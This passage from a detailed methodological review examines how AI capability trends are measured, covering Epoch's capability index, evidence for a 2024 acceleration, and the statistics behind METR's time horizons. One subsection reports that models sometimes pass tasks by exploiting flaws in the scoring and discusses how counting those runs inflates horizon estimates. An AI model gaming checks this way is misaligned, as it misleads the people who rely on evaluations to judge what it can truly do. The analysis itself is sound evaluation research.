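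The bias is much smaller for the ECI. In data from September 2026, Epoch AI gives 90% intervals of 148.9 to 152.5 for GPT-5 Pro and 159.3 to 165.8 for Claude Fable 5. These imply standard errors of about 1.1 and 2.0 points, and the models may share part of the error. The index has recently risen by about 14 points a year, so a model that is six months old is typically 7 points behind and has almost no chance of holding the record through luck. Because only recent models are realistic candidates for the record, luck inflates it by about the same amount each year, which raises the whole trend line without changing its slope.

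The slope would change if the number of competing models changed. The best score is on average 0.85 standard errors too high with 3 equally good models at the frontier, and 1.54 with 10. Growth from 3 to 10 over two years would add half a point a year to the trend, which is small compared with 14 points a year.

Individual records are less certain than the trend. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, o3-pro beat o3 by 0.5, and Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8. All three margins are smaller than the standard errors, so some of these models may not have been better than the previous record-holder.

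### The break in April 2024

To look for a speed-up, Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the record-setting models and estimated the date at which the slope changes as part of the fit. The estimated date was April 2024. Capability grew by 0.352 units a year before then and 0.689 afterwards, a speed-up of 1.95x. This was just below the 2x minimum they had set for counting a speed-up as a detection.

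They also tested the method on artificial data. They simulated models and benchmarks over several years, gave each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and made capability growth double at a known date. With moderate noise, the method detected the change within two to three months if all models sped up. But it also often reported a speed-up when there was none. The false-positive rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the period.

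A test like this is too sensitive to settle the question. Even if it never missed a real speed-up, a positive result would raise the odds of one by a factor of only 2.6, which would take a 50% probability to about 72%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations, then looking for other evidence before drawing a conclusion.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI used the ECI scores of 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. It relaxed its usual filter to include models from before 2023, and 17 of the 149 set a record. For each of 5,000 possible break dates, Epoch fitted two lines that met at that date. The best fit put the break on 8 April 2024, with scores growing by 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 afterwards.

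Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch compared them using the AIC and BIC, measures of fit that penalise extra parameters. Lower values are better. The AIC was 43.6 for two lines and 48.8 for one, and the BIC was 47.0 for two lines and 50.4 for one. With 17 points, the standard small-sample correction would reduce the two-line fit's AIC advantage from 5.2 to 2.7. The usual penalty is probably also too small when the break date is chosen from thousands of candidates.

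Epoch then resampled the data 2,000 times. The two-line fit had the better AIC in 90% of the samples and the better BIC in about 80%. The 90% interval for the speed-up was 1.3x to 3.1x, and the interval for the break date ran from March 2023 to August 2024. The evidence for some acceleration is fairly good, but the size and date of the acceleration are uncertain.

The result also depends on a few early records. The table shows how Epoch's fit changes when the records change but the break stays at 8 April 2024.

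| Records in the fit | Growth before the break (points a year) | Growth after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 17, as Epoch fitted them | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.85x |
| GPT-4 lowered by 4 points | 8.3 | 15.8 | 1.9x |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.0 | 15.9 | 2.0x |
| Without the first three records | 4.5 | 16.0 | 3.6x |

GPT-4's record score may well have been lucky. The March 2023 version set the record at 125.8, but the June version scored 121.9. Lowering the March score to 121.9 hardly changes the slopes, because GPT-4 comes near the middle of the period before the break.

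The change to Gemini 1.5 Pro concerns its release date. Epoch's data for this analysis list one Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024, with a score of 132.3. Its later data list a May version at 127.2 and a September version at 132.7, so the 132.3 is probably the September version's score with the May version's date. Without that entry, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have set the record in June, and the speed-up would be slightly larger.

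The first three records matter most. As with the running top ten for compute, the first model in the series, Gopher (ECI 104), qualifies automatically. GLaM beat it five days later, Megatron-Turing NLG followed in January 2022 at 110, and GPT-3.5 reached 118.6 in March. The series rose by almost 15 points in 14 weeks, partly because it was still catching up with the best models of the time. This makes growth before the break look faster and hides some of the speed-up. The 3.6x figure isn't reliable either, because it is based on only three records before the break.

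### Reasoning and non-reasoning models

The 90% interval for the break ends in August 2024, a few weeks before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Those models could still have caused the break, because Epoch's two lines had to meet and the fit couldn't include a sudden jump. A jump in September would appear as a bend some months earlier.

Epoch's September 2026 analysis instead fits separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. It counts every model released after GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as reasoning, along with seven named earlier models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and all others as non-reasoning. It fits each line only to the models that set a record within their group. The line through the 13 reasoning records rises by 14 points a year, and the line through the 10 non-reasoning records rises by 6.

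The two lines also start at different levels. In September 2024, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at about 132.6. The gap of 4.7 points equals almost nine months of progress at the slower rate.

However, the slower rate depends heavily on one model, GPT-4, which scored 126.2 in March 2023. The next non-reasoning record, Claude 3 Opus, came almost a year later and was only 0.3 points higher. Over the following year, the non-reasoning record rose by 11 points. A line through all ten records has a slope of 6.4 points a year, but without GPT-4 the slope is 10.8. GPT-4 lowers the slope this much because it scored unusually high for its date and comes at the start, where a point has the most influence.

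GPT-4 could reasonably be kept, because Epoch considers it the first true frontier model in the standard index, and the year of near-stagnation that followed may well have been real. But keeping it means that the comparison of 14 with 6 mixes that slow year with the faster progress of 2024. Non-reasoning models were already improving by almost 11 points a year before GPT-4.5 ended their series, which suggests that part of the speed-up began before reasoning models and had other causes.

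The rule for classifying models probably matters less. For example, it classifies GPT-4.1 as a reasoning model because of its release date, but GPT-4.1 scored far below the record, so it doesn't affect the line. A bigger problem is that the split closely follows release dates, so anything else that changed in late 2024 would also show up as a difference between the two groups.

A line fitted to records also isn't affected by the time since the latest one, though it would be if the series contained a value for every day. The last reasoning record in the data is Claude Fable 5, which reached 162.5 in June 2026. No model had beaten it by the start of September, when the fitted line had risen to about 165. The record was then only just inside Epoch's 90% prediction interval, which started at about 162.

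### Four ways to turn releases into a series

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares several series of this kind. It uses four measures of capability:

- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a result for GPT-3.5
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index of mathematical ability, estimated from the results of individual questions on several maths benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools.

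For WeirdML, Epoch corrects for both guessing and the highest score a model can reach on each question. It sets scores below the guessing rate to zero. This avoids the bias from dropping weak models, but it makes unlucky scores look slightly better than they were.

For each measure, Epoch builds the series in four ways.

| Series | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Records | Each model that beat all earlier ones, at its release date |
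| Named releases | The main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record |
| Daily maximum | The best score available on each day |
| Daily interpolated | A value for each day on a straight line from one record to the next |

Only the series of named releases doesn't select models by their scores, so it largely avoids the running-maximum bias. Some selection may remain, because a company is more likely to give a model a new number if it performs well.

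The two daily series give each month the same weight. In a series of records, each release counts equally, so a month with four records has four times the influence of a month with one. The catch-up in early 2022 is an example.

A different problem with the daily maximum is that more frequent releases can look like faster progress. Suppose the best model inside the companies improves steadily by 12 points a year, and the companies release a model every six months in the first year and every month in the second. The daily maximum stays flat between releases, so it trails the best internal model by an average of 3 points in the first year and half a point in the second. Its yearly average therefore rises by 14.5 points instead of 12. Interpolation removes the flat stretches and gives the correct 12.

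Interpolation can leak later data into a hindcast, because the value for any day between two records depends on the later one. The analyst therefore has to rebuild the series for each forecast date, using only the records available by then. A daily series also contains hundreds of values derived from about a dozen records, so ordinary standard errors would be much too small.

### Eight curves and their forecasts

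Epoch fitted eight curves to each series. In the table, y is capability and t is the time since the first observation. The other letters are fitted constants.

| Curve | Formula | Progress over time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Can jump and change speed with reasoning models |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a break | Changes speed at most once |
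| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Speeds up slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Speeds up steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Speeds up at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Speeds up by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at time t₀ |

For the time horizon, these curves describe its logarithm, so a straight line means the horizon itself grows exponentially, and the exponential curve means it grows faster than exponentially.

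A curve with more constants can usually fit past data more closely, so Epoch compared the curves by their forecasts. It fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff date, measured its errors on later data, then added one observation and repeated this. The first ECI forecasts start in June 2024. Before comparing the results, Epoch chose the average error over the six months after each cutoff as its main measure.

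Epoch also checked how easily the ranking could change by removing one release at a time, or a block of 10% of the days, from each series and recording whether another curve then beat the winner. It counted any curve that did so in at least 5% of these trials among the best-performing curves. Epoch calls this an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. The reasoning split did best across these three, with a one-off jump followed by progress two to three times faster than for non-reasoning models. But several of the smoothly accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch couldn't determine a precise growth rate. The choice between them matters for long forecasts because the reasoning split predicts steady progress after the jump, whereas the hyperbolic curve predicts infinite capability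 at a fixed date.

The reasoning split benefits from hindsight. Epoch included this curve in 2026, but in June 2024 nobody outside the companies could have known that a new kind of model would appear in September and need its own line. The curve's low error is good evidence that there was a break in the past trend, but weaker evidence that this way of forecasting will work when the next break comes.

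The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line forecast it best. Epoch suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on tasks like WeirdML's, which allow few attempts and no tools. It also notes that the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

Epoch's main conclusions held for all four ways of building the series, so the acceleration is unlikely to come from more frequent releases or from the running maximum. But all four series use the same underlying scores, so their agreement doesn't rule out an error in those scores.

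### Benchmarks written in response to models

The choice of benchmarks could cause such an error. Researchers write new tests when existing ones become too easy, and aim for questions that current models fail but the next ones might answer. Developers then work to improve their scores on those tests. Krakauer points out that this creates a feedback loop that psychological tests of people don't have.

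The loop could make several measures accelerate at once. From 2024, developers put more effort into maths and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch says that its three accelerating measures are concentrated in these fields, and that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much. The rise in scores would then be real but narrow, and it would be a mistake to treat it as an estimate of general progress in AI capabilities.

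The measures also overlap. The current ECI includes METR's time horizons among its 59 benchmarks, and it shares FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and a mock olympiad exam with the maths index. If all three measures speed up in the same year, that is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

Changes in the tests could even make progress appear to speed up when it did not. The index converts scores to capability using each benchmark's estimated slope. A rise from 20% to 80% is a change of 2.8 logits, which means 1.4 units of capability if the slope is 2 and 2.8 units if it is 1. If the estimated slopes of newer benchmarks were too low, recent models would seem to improve faster than they did. The joint fit can correct this only through models scored on both old and new tests, and only if all benchmarks follow an S-curve of the same basic shape.

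Ho and colleagues replaced the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it predicted held-out scores about as well, so the scores don't fully determine the curve's shape. The two shapes translate very high and very low scores into different amounts of capability, so an estimated speed-up is more convincing if it appears with both.

Ho and colleagues also looked for signs that developers had tuned their models to particular tests. They compared benchmarks on which at least one leading developer had published a result with benchmarks on which none had. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group, or less than three months of progress at the average rate, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. This is some evidence that tuning didn't greatly inflate the estimated level of capability, but it doesn't test whether the gap grew after 2024. Developers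 may also improve on a type of task without reporting a score on the benchmark that tests it.

In another check, Ho and colleagues refitted the index to 100 random selections of benchmarks. The median growth rate was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the estimates were between 0.43 and 0.64, so the trend doesn't depend on a few unusual benchmarks. But any bias that affects the whole pool of benchmarks would also affect random selections from it, so this check doesn't address the objection.

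Krakauer tested a related worry, that a single capability index might reflect little more than later models doing better on everything. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, one common factor explained 90% of the variation in scores. After he subtracted a linear time trend from each benchmark, the common factor still explained 77%. Models that scored above the trend on one benchmark therefore tended to do so on the others, which supports combining the scores.

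That support may be weaker for the period after the supposed speed-up. On a set of four benchmarks, the common factor explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models since September 2024. The later group has only four models, and Krakauer says the change can't be confirmed statistically. But if models have started to specialise, the growth of any single index will depend more on which benchmarks it includes.

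## Excluded tasks, attempts and models in METR's time horizons

Time horizons are among the measures on which Epoch found an acceleration since 2023. To calculate their doubling time, METR fits a curve to each model's task results to get that model's horizon, then fits a line to the horizons against release date. The test is small and the best models are close to its upper limit, so a few results can change the estimates considerably.

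### From task results to a doubling time

METR proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Time Horizon 1.1, the version it introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks from three sets: 66 short tasks from SWAA, 157 from the larger HCAST, and five research problems from RE-Bench. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

Each model attempts each task several times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR then fits the curve

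p = σ(β·(ln h − ln t)),

where p is the probability of success, t is the time a skilled human needs for the task, and σ is the S-shaped function. The fit gives each model its own h, which is the 50% horizon, and its own β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other success rate p is

h·(1/p − 1)^(1/β),

which gives h·(1/4)^(1/β) for 80%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. These imply a β of 0.6.

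METR groups similar tasks into about 80 families. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a single unrelated task. To get confidence intervals, it repeatedly redraws the families, tasks and attempts at random and refits the curve.

The second stage fits an ordinary least-squares line to log₂(h) against release date. The fit gives every model the same weight, although some horizons are much less certain than others. The 95% interval for GPT-4 runs from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes. For Opus 4.6 it runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). A one-stage Bayesian model, like the one in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, can account for these differences.

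### Why better results can lower the horizon

In a March 2026 note, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The altered results are better than the real ones, so the drop in the 50% horizon does not reflect lower ability.

The cause is the shape of the curve. The next table compares the curves before and after the change. Its probabilities are calculated from the rounded horizons, assuming a new 80% horizon of 2.1 hours.

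| Task length | Predicted success, real results | Predicted success, short tasks all solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.8% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
| 6 hours | 60% | 60% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |

Strong models occasionally fail very easy tasks. Maximum likelihood penalises such a failure heavily if the curve predicted almost certain success. A failure on a 1-minute task lowers the log-likelihood by 6.0 on the steep curve, compared with 3.9 on the shallow one. A failure on a 6-hour task lowers it by about 0.9 on either curve. A few failures on easy tasks can therefore make the fitted curve shallower.

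The two curves cross at about 6 hours, and the 50% horizon is beyond that point. A shallower curve predicts more failures on short tasks but more successes on long ones, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. The longest task in the suite takes 30 hours, so there is little evidence to constrain the curve at that end. METR found a substantial reduction only for Opus 4.6, probably because it was the closest to the limit of the suite.

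A mistake in METR's statistical model had a similar effect. Until 3 March 2026, METR's fit included regularization, a penalty on β² that made every curve slightly too shallow. This raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak models, whose horizons are close to the lengths of the suite's shortest tasks. Removing the penalty reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

The mistake therefore made progress look a little too fast. Even a large correction to one horizon can have only a small effect on the trend. Suppose the latest horizon falls by 20% and the horizon of a model from two years earlier stays the same. That removes 0.32 of a doubling. If the doubling time was 89 days, there were 8.2 doublings in those two years before the correction and 7.88 after it, so the corrected doubling time is about 93 days.

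METR also tried about ten other ways to fit the results. Some allowed for occasional failures on easy tasks, for example by capping the predicted success rate at 99.5%. Others smoothed the success rates without assuming a formula. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5, and the 80% horizons differed by a factor of 2.

METR compared the methods by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting each model's results on it. A logistic curve with the same slope, β, for every model predicted best. This curve gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes. A shared slope seems better for measuring a trend, because failures on easy tasks can no longer flatten one model's curve much. It would still mislead if newer models really had shallower curves.

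In a January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) had already pointed out that its 80% horizons depend too much on the rest of the curve, so a model that does better on very hard tasks can get a lower 80% horizon. METR thought a more flexible curve would be better, but had kept the simple one partly because it was easier to understand.

### Leaving out the public tasks

Of the 228 tasks, 34 have public text or solutions, including all five from RE-Bench, so developers could train their models on them. When METR excluded these 34 tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, some up and some down. Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

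METR found little sign of contamination, although the difference looks like a result of it. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks suggested that Opus 4.6 hadn't memorised the RE-Bench problems. Almost all of the difference comes from RE-Bench. On four of its five tasks, the previous model, Opus 4.5, succeeded in 0% to 50% of attempts, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. In these tasks, a model has to get the best possible result on a measurable goal, and Opus 4.6 does unusually well on that kind of work in other tests too.

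The filter therefore removed tasks that might have leaked, along with every RE-Bench task. If Opus 4.6 had been exposed to the solutions, the lower estimate of 7 hours 11 minutes would correct a bias. It seems more likely that it had not, in which case the lower estimate describes a different mix of tasks and uses less evidence. Analyzing the public HCAST tasks separately would help show which is true, since 129 similar private tasks remain for comparison.

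A few tasks can have this much influence because results vary more between tasks than between attempts at the same task. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, for example, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Adding tasks would reduce the uncertainty in its time horizon, but more attempts at the same tasks would hardly help.

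The suite has only 31 tasks of 8 hours or more. METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty, often a factor of 2 in each direction, and says that reasonable changes to the analysis generally leave the horizons within the published intervals. These intervals are very wide, so staying within them is an easy test. In Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, METR's David Rein calls the measurement "extremely noisy".

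### How long the tasks really take

The task times on the curve's horizontal axis also have errors. For most tasks, METR paid skilled people to attempt them and took the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If nobody succeeded or nobody tried, a researcher estimated the time.

Leaving out failed human attempts selects on the outcome, which can make the estimated human time for a task too short. Suppose two people finish a task in 4 and 9 hours and a third gives up after 12. The geometric mean of the two successful times is 6 hours. If the third person had finished at 12 hours, the mean of all three would have been about 7.6 hours, and longer if they had needed more time. Human times that are too short make the models' time horizons too short as well.

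ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with failed attempts included, and they rose by 28–47%. METR describes a bias in the opposite direction. The people it paid knew less about each task's background than someone who does similar work every day, so they probably took longer.

An error of the same percentage on every task doesn't change the doubling time. If every task takes 40% longer than its label, every horizon rises by 40%. The doubling time changes only if the percentage error grows or shrinks with task length. For example, if the true time is proportional to the labelled time to the power 1.1, a doubling time of 131 days becomes 119 days.

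The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. Including the uncertainty in human times made the intervals for the horizons 14% wider. One possible bias remains untested because METR hasn't published the necessary data. If the people who attempted the harder tasks were more skilled, those tasks would look too short compared with the easier ones, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one.

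### Adding noise to estimate its effect

Random errors in the task lengths affect the horizons even if they average to zero. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of 3 of the true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. These errors mix easier and harder tasks at each labelled length, which flattens the curve. Like failures on easy tasks, this raises a strong model's 50% horizon and lowers its 80% horizon.

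Capping all task lengths at 8 hours, as described in the first section, lowered recent 50% horizons by only 10–15%, and some still exceeded 8 hours. METR concludes that long tasks with badly overestimated lengths are not the main reason for the high horizons. The cap does not correct smaller errors, such as labelling a 2-hour task as 6 hours.

METR therefore also used SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can remove unknown errors from the data, but anyone can add more and see what happens:

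1. METR estimated how large the existing errors were, using tasks that several people had completed and tasks with both an estimate and a measured time.
2. It multiplied the task lengths by additional random errors of the same kind, with a variance λ times that of the existing ones, and refitted the curve. It repeated this 200 times for each value of λ.
3. It described the average change in the horizon with the formula H(λ)/H(0) = e^(cλ).
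4. It set λ to −1, which stands for removing the existing errors, and got an adjusted horizon of H(0)·e^(−c).

For Opus 4.6, c is about 0.45. Doubling the variance of the errors raises the 50% horizon by 56% on average, so removing the errors should lower it by 36%. But when METR added about as much noise as the data already contain, the 95% range of results ran from no change to a 150% increase.

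The table shows the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 under each of four curves. The unadjusted horizons for the last three curves are calculated from METR's rounded percentages.

| Curve | All tasks, unadjusted | All tasks, SIMEX | Private tasks, SIMEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve | 11h 59m | 7h 38m | 5h 20m |
| Logistic with success capped at 99.5% | 11h 13m | 7h 4m | 5h 9m |
| Logistic with the same slope for all models | 8h 21m | 7h 51m | 5h 36m |
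| Weibull survival curve | 11h 10m | 6h 49m | 5h 13m |

The adjusted horizons are much closer together than the unadjusted ones. The shared-slope curve hardly changes, presumably because noise can't flatten one model's curve separately from the others. This suggests METR's usual curve gives a higher figure partly because of errors in the task lengths.

METR says noise could account for 25–40% of Opus 4.6's horizon, though it can't rule out any share from 0% to 60% for the best models. SIMEX extrapolates from noisier data to noise-free data, which nobody has observed. It also assumes the errors are independent, so it can't correct a mistake that all the researchers' estimates share.

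Each of these changes, made alone, leaves the estimate for Opus 4.6 within its published interval, which starts at 5.3 hours. Combining private tasks with SIMEX brings all four estimates close to that lower limit, and two of them fall slightly below it. Most of the changes lower the estimate, so 12 hours is probably too high for this set of tasks. Including failed human attempts would offset some of the reduction.

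The doubling time is less sensitive than the horizon itself. GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Opus 4.6 came out 35 months later. Over that period, the horizon doubled every 4.7 months if Opus 4.6's is 12 hours, and every 5.5 months if it is 5 hours 20 minutes. Using the lower figure more than halves the latest horizon but makes the estimated growth only about 16% slower.

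### Runs in which the model cheats

Models sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. METR searches for such runs with language models, keywords and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the scores. In the January update, METR also revised or removed some tasks that were easy to pass this way.

In June 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if cheating runs count as failures, 71 hours if they are discarded, and over 270 hours if they count as successes.

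To see how the rules can have such different results, suppose a model makes ten attempts at a group of long tasks. It succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in two and cheats in five.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Successes | Runs counted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 3 | 10 | 30% |
| Discard | 3 | 5 | 60% |
| Count as successes | 8 | 10 | 80% |

Under the first rule, the model's 50% horizon is probably shorter than these tasks. Under the other two, the curve is still above 50% at this length, so the horizon is longer. Once a model passes more than half of the longest tasks, its horizon depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, so the estimates of 71 and 270 hours are extrapolations. METR treats any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable.

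Discarding the cheating runs is neutral only if the honest runs are representative. A model probably cheats more often when it can't find an honest solution. If so, discarding the cheating runs mostly removes attempts that would otherwise have failed, which biases the success rate upwards. Any task on which the model always cheats disappears from the data.

Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes the task as intended, which is useful to someone who wants to know how much work they can delegate to it. This may understate what the model can do, because it might have succeeded honestly in some of the runs where it cheated. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model can get a passing mark, which is weak evidence of whether it can do the work.

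The choice also affects the trend. At a doubling time of 131 days, the gap between 11.3 and 71 hours equals almost a year of progress, and the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours equals about 20 months. If newer models cheat more often than older ones, discarding the runs or counting them as successes makes progress look faster. The same rule should therefore apply to every model in a trend. The best solution would be to remove the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks.

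### Start dates and missing models

The doubling time depends heavily on which years the trend covers. The next table gives the doubling times METR published in January 2026, before the regularization fix. The last column applies the rate from the new tasks to Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours.

| First year of the trend | Old tasks (days) | New tasks (days) | Growth per year, new tasks | Opus 4.5's horizon after one year of growth |
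|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | 196, using old results for three models | 3.6x | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 165 | 131 | 6.9x | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 | 17x | 93 hours |

Choosing a start date selects on the predictor, so it doesn't bias the slope if the true trend is a straight line. Here the slope changes a lot, so either growth sped up or the sample is too small to tell. On the new tasks, the interval for the doubling time from 2023 onward is 107 to 161 days. METR gives no interval for the line starting in 2024, which is fitted to fewer models.

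Much of the difference between 131 and 89 days comes from two versions of GPT-4. On the new tasks, the March 2023 version has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and the November version 3.6. The trend that starts in 2023 includes this standstill, which a 2024 start excludes. GPT-4 had the same effect on the non-reasoning trend in Epoch's capability index.

The scale itself may also explain some of the speed. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and instead estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose almost steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

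The leading models passed through this easy stretch in 2024. GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes in May, and o1 had a horizon of about 40 minutes in December. Those three doublings took seven months, and the next three, to the 320 minutes of Opus 4.5, took almost a year. A line that starts in 2024 combines the two periods, so its doubling time of 89 days may be too short for forecasts about long tasks. Opus 4.6 complicates this argument, because it came two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had a horizon more than twice as long.

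But we can't tell from that result which trend is right. Starting from Opus 4.5, the three doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days predict time horizons of 7, 8 and 10 hours on Opus 4.6's release date. All three predictions are well inside Opus 4.6's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

Forecasters have to choose a start date for the trend they extrapolate. In January 2026, Cotra calculated that the long-run trend would give the best model a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent growth might be faster, she raised her median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By March she considered this forecast much too conservative.

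Missing models can also change the slope of the fitted trend. METR can't test every release, and it publishes a time horizon only if it has an estimate it is confident in. Its 2026 list of recent models without a published horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. If models are missing because staff time is limited, the omissions have little effect on the trend. But the strongest models are also the hardest to measure on this suite. If their estimates are more likely to stay unpublished, the series loses its highest recent values and growth looks too slow.

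### Joining two versions of the test

For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others. It re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer available. It skipped GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because they would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. It also skipped models that were far behind the frontier when they came out, because they were unlikely to affect the trend.

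That last reason is sound for a trend in the best available models. But leaving out weaker models makes the two versions harder to compare, because those models also show how the old scale relates to the new one.

The new tasks lowered the time horizons of early models and raised those of recent ones. The horizons of the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. This makes the trend line steeper even though the models haven't changed.

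METR switched to different evaluation software at the same time. To isolate the effect of the switch, it ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. The differences had no consistent direction. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. With the new tasks, the differences were very small. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 ran on the old software both times, so the switch can't explain the 35% fall in its horizon.

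Costa regressed the logarithm of the new horizon on the logarithm of the old one for seven models with horizons on both versions. A slope of 1 would mean that the new tasks multiply every horizon by the same factor, which wouldn't change the doubling time. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390, so one doubling on the old scale corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new scale.

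A factor of 1.206 is enough to explain METR's shorter doubling times. Dividing 165 and 109 days by 1.206 gives 137 and 90 days, close to the 131 and 89 that METR found. Across Costa's interval, the change of test alone could shorten 165 days to anywhere from 119 to 162.

Leaving out one model at a time gave slopes from 1.126 to 1.275, so no single model is responsible for the result. But with only seven models, the comparison has just a 63% chance of detecting a true slope of 1.206. Costa estimates that it would take about 31 models to reliably detect a 10% departure from 1, assuming the same noise and a similar range of horizons. His regression also treats the old horizons as exact. Errors in them would normally make the slope too low, although errors shared by both versions could have the opposite effect.

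A more specific weakness is that the slope depends on the two versions of GPT-4. METR's January table also has both horizons for seven models, and the same regression on them gives a slope of 1.26. Without the two versions of GPT-4, the slope for the remaining five is 1.03. Leaving out one model at a time doesn't show this, because the other GPT-4 keeps the slope high. Costa's slope may be lower than 1.26 because he used figures recorded in August, after the regularization fix.

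The five remaining models all came out in 2025, and their horizons rose by 23% on average. The new tasks seem to have raised these models' horizons without changing how fast they grow. The gap that widened is mostly the one between GPT-4 and the 2025 models. This reading is tentative because there are only five models, but it suggests that converting every old horizon with one formula would be unsafe.

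GPT-3.5, one of the three earliest models, has a horizon of about 30 seconds on the old tasks. Its horizon on the new suite is probably much closer to that than to the 9 seconds the seven-model line would give, because all the added tasks came from HCAST and the horizon of such a weak model depends mainly on the short SWAA tasks. It was therefore reasonable for METR to keep the old values for the three earliest models, even though this mixes two scales in one line.

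Costa made a similar comparison between the MMLU exam and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, using six models. The slope was 0.98 on a logit scale, which suggests that the new test shifts the scale without stretching it, but 1.31 on raw scores and 1.98 on their logarithms. Whether a new test stretches the old scale can therefore depend on how the analyst transforms the scores. Costa recommends planning for a change of test by running a fixed group of models, spanning the full range of ability, on both versions.

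Costa's wider audit covers 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Only seven have both a METR horizon and an estimate of training compute, so there is little basis for a trend of horizon against compute. No open-weight model in the audit has a horizon. METR had measured several in 2025, including models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series, but Costa used only the newer version of the test. METR also supplied 52 of the 71 capability results and similar measurements he collected. These 52 share tasks and methods, so agreement among them is weak evidence that the trend would appear on an independent test.

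### Longer and more open-ended tasks

METR changed its test again on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on work relevant to AI research and development. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite includes much longer tasks than before and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgement than on programming.

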